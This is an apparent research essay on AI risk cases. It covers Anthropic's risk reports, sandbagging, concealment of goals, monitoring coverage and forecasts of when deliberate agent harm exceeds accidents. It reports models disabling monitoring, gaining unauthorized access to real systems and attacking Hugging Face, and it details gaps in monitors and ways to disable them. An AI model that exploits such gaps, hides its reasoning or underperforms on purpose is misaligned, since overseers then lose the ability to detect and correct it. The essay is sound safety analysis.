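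Sandbagging is the hardest problem to rule out. A developer can argue that because a model can't reason about deceiving anyone, it isn't sandbagging. But Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is circular if the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires, as a test of scheming does. The developer could instead monitor the model for signs that it intends to sandbag, but a monitor that reads only what the model writes fails once the model can hide its reasoning.

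The usual remedy is to train the model on examples of excellent performance, but this works only if the examples suit the model. If a model solves physics problems best by writing simulations, training it on examples that use only equations could make it look less able than it is.

Developers can also compare successive models. If a new model is better at most things but no better at a dangerous task, they should investigate. This check works only if abilities grow predictably and the steps between models are small.

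### What Anthropic stopped counting as missing

Early on, developers gave up the argument that models cannot scheme at all. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, could already disable its monitoring in Apollo Research's traffic-planning test. Since then, developers have mostly argued about how well models can scheme.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues expressed moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection, but they didn't consider this sufficient on its own. METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the work with access to evidence beyond the report, and both endorsed the rating of "very low" risk, although they doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

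The pilot was practice, because Anthropic's policy at the time required a full case about misaligned goals only after a model passed a capability threshold, and none had. By Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was no longer waiting for a model to pass it. The company had committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, because it no longer wanted compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. It therefore stopped relying on one argument from inability, without declaring that any model had passed the threshold.

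In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic still relied on two other arguments from inability. The first was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous, lasting goals from its alignment assessment. The second was that limits on the model's opaque reasoning and on its ability to carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing monitoring and security.

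Two months later, Anthropic dropped the claim about long-term plans because it believed that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in the risk scenarios if it was unmonitored and free to retry. The company would generally rely only on limits to the model's reliability and to its ability to act covertly, and the second limit protects a company only if somebody is watching the model. Anthropic had therefore given up what Balesni and colleagues call a harm inability argument for those scenarios, since that argument has to hold even when nobody is trying to stop the model.

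| Date of report | Main models | What Anthropic thought the models lacked | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | The ability to carry out complex sabotage reliably and undetected | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The ability to hide dangerous goals, reason opaquely at length and carry out complex long-term plans | Very low, but not negligible |
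| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The ability to do the required tasks covertly and without retries | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Strong covert capabilities | Low |

Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in April partly because it believed its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved. It tested its training monitor on varied, realistic reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. But Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

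In February, one of Anthropic's reasons for arguing that Opus 4.6 was probably safe was that it closely resembled Opus 4.5, which many people had used without finding signs of a hidden goal. In April, Anthropic gave this kind of argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier releases had been. An advance that large also makes it harder to detect sandbagging by comparing successive models.

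### Why the August argument depends on concealment

The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as of July 15. Anthropic built its case from eight claims, the first of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi's summary of the evidence, the models were bad at opaque reasoning, keeping things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

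For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic then considers three quantities:

expected harm = P(misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of harm that safeguards miss

Claim 1 affects the first quantity because a clean record is evidence of good goals only if misconduct would have left a trace.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal, and months of monitoring turn up no warning signs. The table shows how much this should reassure the developer, assuming that a model without such a goal never triggers a warning. All the numbers are made up.

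| Could the model hide a dangerous goal well? | Chance that monitoring would reveal such a goal | Chance of a dangerous goal after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No | 95% | 0.6% |
| Probably not (a 20% chance that it could) | 78% | 2.4% |
| Yes | 10% | 9% |

A one-in-five chance that the model could hide a dangerous goal makes the remaining risk about four times as high. About 82% of that risk comes from the possibility that the model has such a goal and is hiding it well, so more monitoring of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

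Claim 1 also affects how much harm the safeguards miss. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's main argument is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. If detection were random, with a 5% chance of catching each harmful act, monitors would catch at least one of 100 acts more than 99% of the time. But a model that could identify gaps in the monitoring could act in those gaps every time.

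Anthropic's account of its own monitoring shows several gaps. One monitor reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. The monitoring also skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that those steps can't be dangerous. A filter on what the monitors flag reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Anthropic also knew of simple ways for a model to disable the monitoring.

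The models didn't mention these weaknesses when Anthropic asked them to guess the most important ones. That is modest evidence that the models didn't know about them, but a model planning to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it. A METR staff member also attacked the system and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The more severe ones were still there, which limits how reassuring this result is.

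Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but objects that most of the evidence comes from evaluations, on which a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately underperform. Balesni and colleagues identified this circularity. Evidence from models' internal activity helps somewhat because it doesn't depend on their written output.

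A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody has checked all of it. One of the four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in January 2026. Anthropic found this case only in August, six months after rating that model's risk as very low. Its first search for such cases had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The record is therefore better evidence than it was in February, at least about misconduct that a model doesn't hide.

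### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary that had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "low" instead of "very low." The August report raised the rating to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Even so, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low." Thezvi replies that "very low" would be misleading at best and leans toward "medium." He also notes that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as poisoned training data, as low. The overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic doesn't seem to define these terms numerically, so readers can't tell whether the change means the risk doubled or grew by much more.

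Anthropic has warned that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and Thezvi gives a reason to take that warning seriously. A model that understands what it would lose if caught has no reason to try to cause harm until it is likely to succeed. It could therefore acquire an ability long before using it, and its behavior could change abruptly without any new skill. If that's right, we can infer little about the next model from a series of well-behaved ones.

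In November, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, tentatively agreed.

Outside review hasn't settled whether Claim 1 is true. METR's October 2026 review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but they can't test the models or search the records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

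### Formal thresholds

Anthropic's main formal threshold for autonomy now concerns AI research rather than scheming. A model reaches it if automation doubles the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI helped. Thezvi quotes Anthropic describing this as a potential early warning, not proof that the danger has arrived. The threshold is still relevant to deliberate harm because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to sabotage that research.

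Anthropic has not said that this threshold has been reached. One of its tests, CoBench, measures whether a model can find the causes of problems inside the company that people have already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview can solve reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

METR had much more access for this question than for its review of misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't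 crossed the threshold either.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold in the August report. Thezvi finds the new wording acceptable but expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. He argues that developers should honor thresholds even then, because that is the point of committing in advance. The uncertainty about this threshold supports him, since a developer can easily postpone the consequences if reasonable people can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

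Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework came closer to setting a threshold for scheming itself. It defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning." At the lower level, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's readable reasoning. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

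The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as research categories. It set no capability thresholds for them, so OpenAI could not declare that a model had reached one.

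## Can measured trends date the point where deliberate harm overtakes accidents?

Thresholds for dangerous abilities take effect only once a model reaches them, and companies and governments would like more notice. The task horizon has doubled regularly enough that extending the trend could suggest when agents will be able to do serious deliberate harm, but whether such harm overtakes accidents also depends on several other quantities.

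### What has to overtake what

The expected harm of each kind in a year is:

deliberate harm = uses × chance of an attempt × chance of success × damage per success

accidental harm = uses × error rate × damage per error

Uses are the tasks that people give to agents, and the error rate is the share of tasks that end in a harmful accident. The crossover point is the time after which deliberate harm is larger. The number of uses appears in both formulas and cancels, so deliberate harm is larger when

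chance of success > (error rate × damage per error) / (chance of an attempt × damage per success)

In a hypothetical year, agents do a billion tasks. One task in 10,000 ends in an accident, which costs $10,000 on average. In one task in a million, the agent attempts deliberate harm. One percent of these attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. An accident has a one in 10 billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, compared with one in 100,000 for a successful deliberate act.

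| Measure | Accidents | Deliberate harm at 1% success | Deliberate harm if every attempt succeeds | Success rate at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful events | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| Expected damage | $1 billion | $500 million | $50 billion | 2% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |

People who agree on every number can still disagree by many years about when deliberate harm overtakes accidents, because the date depends on what they compare. Deliberate harm is already more likely than accidents to cause a catastrophe. Its expected damage overtakes that of accidents when the success rate doubles. Greater ability can never make deliberate events outnumber accidents, because agents make only 1,000 attempts at deliberate harm and cause 100,000 accidents.

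The crossover point is also a poor measure of danger. If better testing cut accidents to a tenth, the crossover for expected damage would fall from a success rate of 2% to 0.2%. Deliberate harm would then already account for more expected damage than accidents, although the world would be safer. If people instead gave agents ten times as many tasks, the crossover would stay where it was, but a catastrophe would be about ten times as likely.

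The definition of an attempt also matters. If it includes every knowing breach of a rule, and not only harm by agents with goals of their own, attempts become more likely, but the average successful attempt does less damage.

Greater ability can change any of these quantities, but the horizon bears most directly on the chance of success, so a forecaster who dates the crossover from the horizon alone treats the others as known.

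### Extending the line

Suppose an unwanted plan contains 167 hours of skilled human work, about a month at full time. The best agents' 50% horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the horizon keeps growing at that rate, the wait in months is

wait = doubling time × log₂(f × plan length / current horizon)

Here f is the 50% horizon the agent needs to reach the required reliability, divided by the length of the plan. It is 1 for a 50% chance of success. For a 99% chance, it is about 69 if the hazard rate is constant and about 420 if the hazard rate falls during the task as in a Weibull curve with k = 0.7.

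If the hazard is constant, for example, a 99% chance requires a 50% horizon of about 11,500 hours. That is 288 times the current horizon, or 8.2 doublings, which take 29 months. The dates in the table count from late November 2026.

| Required chance of success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 90%, constant hazard | 17 months (spring 2028) | 33 months (autumn 2029) |
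| 99%, constant hazard | 29 months (spring 2029) | 57 months (summer 2031) |
| 99%, k = 0.7 | 39 months (early 2030) | 76 months (early 2033) |

Changing the assumed reliability moves the date by almost three years at the faster rate and by more than five at the slower one. The length of the plan matters less. A plan that takes a full year of work, about 2,000 hours, would become feasible 13 months later at the faster rate. Errors in estimating today's horizon matter even less, as an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about four months.

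The later dates rely on horizons that nobody could measure. A 50% horizon of 11,500 hours is almost six years of one person's work, and the horizon in the last row is about 35 years. METR already has trouble timing people on 40-hour tasks. Even if the horizon grew exactly as predicted, evaluators would have to use other evidence to infer that an agent had reached 99% reliability on month-long plans.

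These dates are also for technical work that nobody is trying to stop. They indicate when an agent could finish a plan of this length, but not whether it would want to or whether anyone would catch it.

### Why anyone trusts the trend

The trend has been steady through several changes in how developers build models. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The data show no slowdown, so they can't be used to estimate where an S-shaped curve would level off. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that's right, requiring higher reliability would delay the date without changing the growth rate much.

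Later analyses of METR's data agree on the speed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) calculated a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it. They call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast" of what customers will do, and that description also fits the table above.

Another advantage is that human working time is a common scale for plans and agents. A forecaster can estimate how long a plan would take a skilled person and compare that with the length of the tasks agents can finish. The term "dangerously capable" is too vague for this comparison. A forecast in hours can also turn out to be wrong, so people can track how accurate forecasts are.

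Most forecasts of slower progress than the trend have done badly. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

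In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the fast and slow trends. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so those predictions were too low. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, but it was still far too low.

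*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown. It put the doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributed much of that speed to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. It argued that they couldn't keep multiplying that spending for long, and expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures showed no sign of this by November 2026, although the slowdown could still come in 2027.

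But some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress speeding up until it reaches superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. The 80% horizon had kept up with a central run of their original model but had grown only two-thirds as fast as their published curve, which contained an error.

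Simply extending the recent trend has predicted benchmarks, revenue and mathematics better than most alternatives. But nobody has a comparable record of predicting when agents would start to do a particular kind of harm.

### Could the date for the ability be wrong?

Agents do much worse on real work than on the checkable software tasks used to measure the trend, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. If the horizon on real work starts 33 times shorter and doubles only every seven months, the wait for a 50% chance of finishing the 167-hour plan rises from 7 months to about 50. The wait for a 99% chance, assuming a constant hazard, rises from 29 months to more than seven years.

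The usual reply is that many technical steps of an unwanted plan are easy to check. We may therefore be able to use the trend to estimate fairly well when agents could carry out the technical part of a secret plan, but not when they could conceal it. An agent needs both abilities, so the date that matters is when it gains the later one, concealment, for which there is no good trend.

Abilities could also arrive suddenly, though the evidence on the horizon itself is mildly reassuring. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might push it to eight hours by August. The runs went ahead without any very large jump, and GPT-5 reached just over two hours. But the horizon averages results on hundreds of tasks, so an agent could suddenly get much better at one skill, such as keeping a secret, with hardly any effect on the average.

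Whether progress looks like a jump may also depend on which models people can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that with public models alone, one can argue that ability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate, but that the acceleration looks continuous when Anthropic's internal models are included. METR's published time horizons cover public models, so a company's best internal agents may reach a given point on the trend line months before METR's chart shows it.

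Sandbagging is a smaller problem for measuring the horizon than for testing concealment. A model that hid half of its horizon would make the forecast date later by only one doubling, or 3.6 months. It would also have to hold back in ordinary programming, where developers train it hard to succeed and customers would notice. Concealment tests have neither a long trend nor everyday use to compare scores with, so a model that held back on them could mislead people about the ability that matters most.

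### What if ability is not the missing part?

Some harms take so little work that extending the trend doesn't help forecast them. Suppose leaking a set of documents takes a person half an hour. Assuming a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon can already do it more than 99% of the time. Whether such a harm occurs then depends on whether an agent tries and whether it has access.

There is no trend line for models' propensity to cause deliberate harm. A change in training can alter it from one model to the next, and a more capable model may have a lower propensity than its predecessor. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR (2025) said it aimed to begin tracking unintended behavior systematically over time, which might eventually produce something like a trend.

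For now, people can only put limits on propensity. If a search of N independent uses finds no attempts, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

3 / (N × d)

where d is the chance that the search would recognize an attempt. A clean search of 100 million uses puts the rate below 3 in 100 million if it would catch every attempt, and below 30 in 100 million if it would catch one in ten.

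Even the lower figure allows 30 attempts in a billion uses. In the made-up year above, 30 successful attempts would do $1.5 billion of damage, more than all the accidents combined. So even a very large clean record can't show that the crossover is still ahead. The record also covers only the models and settings that people searched.

Better supervision could delay deliberate harm even as agents become more capable. Suppose an agent's chance of being able to carry out a plan rises from 10% to 50%, while the chance that supervisors miss the plan falls from 50% to 5%. The agent's overall chance of success then falls from 5% to 2.5%. This scenario is realistic because developers can use each new model to monitor others.

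But the monitors have to be running, and OpenAI had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Supervision also prevents accidents, which are generally easier to spot because nobody is hiding them. If supervision stops 90% of accidents and half of deliberate attempts, total harm falls, but deliberate harm becomes five times as large relative to accidents and would overtake them sooner.

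An agent's access can matter more than several years of progress in ability. OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. By comparison, an agent whose attempts already succeed 10% of the time can become at most ten times as successful, however capable it becomes. A manager's decision to remove a safeguard or grant administrator rights can therefore matter far more than the next model, and extrapolating trends in ability will not predict that decision.

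Supporters of the trend can accept most of this and still use the trend for planning. If developers don't know when propensity or access will change, it is prudent to assume that both will be present by the time an agent can carry out the plan. The extrapolation then gives a deadline for having safeguards in place. This seems its best use, but it only works for harms that need long plans.

### Faster research and shorter doubling times

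If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time may shrink. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 looking for this effect, and held about fifteen interviews. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

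METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

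The estimate depends heavily on the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

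In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Acceleration would shorten the wait most when the required chance of success is high. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for a 50% chance of finishing the 167-hour plan barely changes, at 7 months. For a 99% chance, it falls from 29 months to 21 with a constant hazard, and from 39 to 24 with a k of 0.7, so the uncertainty about reliability matters much less. But a constant 10% speedup implies infinitely many doublings within 36 months, so it can't hold for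 long. The 3.6-month figure may already include some help from AI, in which case halving it because of METR's finding would count that help twice.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher:

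| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste," the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each extra point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
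| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's new estimate or Anthropic's data. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

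Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's earlier model, a speedup this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore comes from runs that were very unlikely under that model. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the miss highly preliminary.

AI progress may not keep accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models when it would do so without additional computing power or staff. AI has to become able to do more research tasks and to do more research with each unit of computing power. Tadepalli estimates a return for each improvement, roughly the number of doublings that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

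Tadepalli used METR's horizon trend to estimate the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return on efficiency was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. So even a very fast horizon trend wouldn't establish whether progress would keep accelerating. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

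Developers' choices can also move the dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI risk shouldn't be treated as a fixed chance of disaster, because its size depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei proposes, among other measures, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. These delays are small compared with the gaps between rows in the first extrapolation above.

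These forecasts concern the automation of research, the automation of office work, or the speed of AI progress, not deliberate harm. The closest link is that an AI better than top experts at virtually every task would by definition be good at deception and evading security. If such an AI arrives by 2028, few arguments that AI agents are incapable of deliberate harm will still hold, though whether it would try to do harm is a separate question.

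*METR Time Horizons* suggested that a horizon of around six months, which it projected for early 2028, would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. METR found nearly that speedup in October 2026, when public models had a horizon of about a week. Internal models were probably better, and the speedup estimate may be too high. Still, forecasters could get the trend right and misjudge the horizon required for a consequence by a factor of 20 or more. The 167 hours in the worked example could be wrong in the same way.

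### What would give earlier warning?

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about continued acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. This shows the value of measuring whatever limits the outcome. For long secret plans, the horizon is no longer the obvious limit. Strategic judgment, concealment and propensity probably are, so a good warning system would concentrate on those.

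Tests of concealment tend to give late warnings because they score only complete success. Suppose a covert task has five stages, and an agent has the same independent chance of passing each.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of completing the covert task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Evaluators who record only the final result will see almost no successes until agents pass each stage about half the time, and then a sudden rise. The increase from about 0% to 3.8% on Anthropic's main test of secret side tasks could be the start of that rise. Scoring each stage separately, such as noticing the monitor or leaving no trace in the reasoning, would show the improvement much earlier and give forecasters a trend to extend.

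Malo and colleagues use a similar approach for software. They track leading indicators, such as what agents can build, beside lagging ones, such as what companies buy, and state in advance what would count against each link between them. Agents' abilities rose sharply around early 2025, but the evidence on purchases was still mixed in late 2026. Anyone watching only the abilities would have expected a bigger change in the market by then. The same method could work for deliberate harm:

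| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and recoveries at fixed points in long tasks | Chance of finishing a plan | Ordinary tasks have no opponent |
| Longest task an agent can do without readable reasoning | Chance of planning unseen | Results on mathematics may not carry over to deception |
| Share of planted attacks that monitors miss | Chance of success under supervision | The attackers may be worse than the agent |
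| Knowing breaches and false reports per million real uses | Chance of an attempt | Hidden breaches don't appear in the count |
| Share of consequential actions that nobody reviews, and agents' permissions | Opportunity | Agents may find access that nobody listed |

Evaluation awareness affects most of these measured trends. If models recognize more of their tests each year, evaluators should put less weight on good test results and more on how models behave in real use.

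Such a combination might have raised an alarm more than a month before agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an unauthorized message board, which was a sign of both propensity and opportunity. The horizon chart gave no reason to expect anything unusual that month. However, the right signs are easier to pick out afterward, and companies probably see many minor breaches that lead nowhere.

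More indicators also mean more false alarms. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, at least one will go off in 41% of years. Requiring at least two to go off in the same year cuts this to 8%, but would miss some real warnings. A sensible compromise might be to investigate every alarm and restrict agents' access when signs of both ability and propensity rise together.

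AI companies hold most of this information. METR can measure a public model's time horizon, but only the developer and those it gives access can see breaches, permissions and monitoring gaps. Unless developers disclose these regularly, the public will keep extrapolating from the time horizon because it is the only measure available to them.
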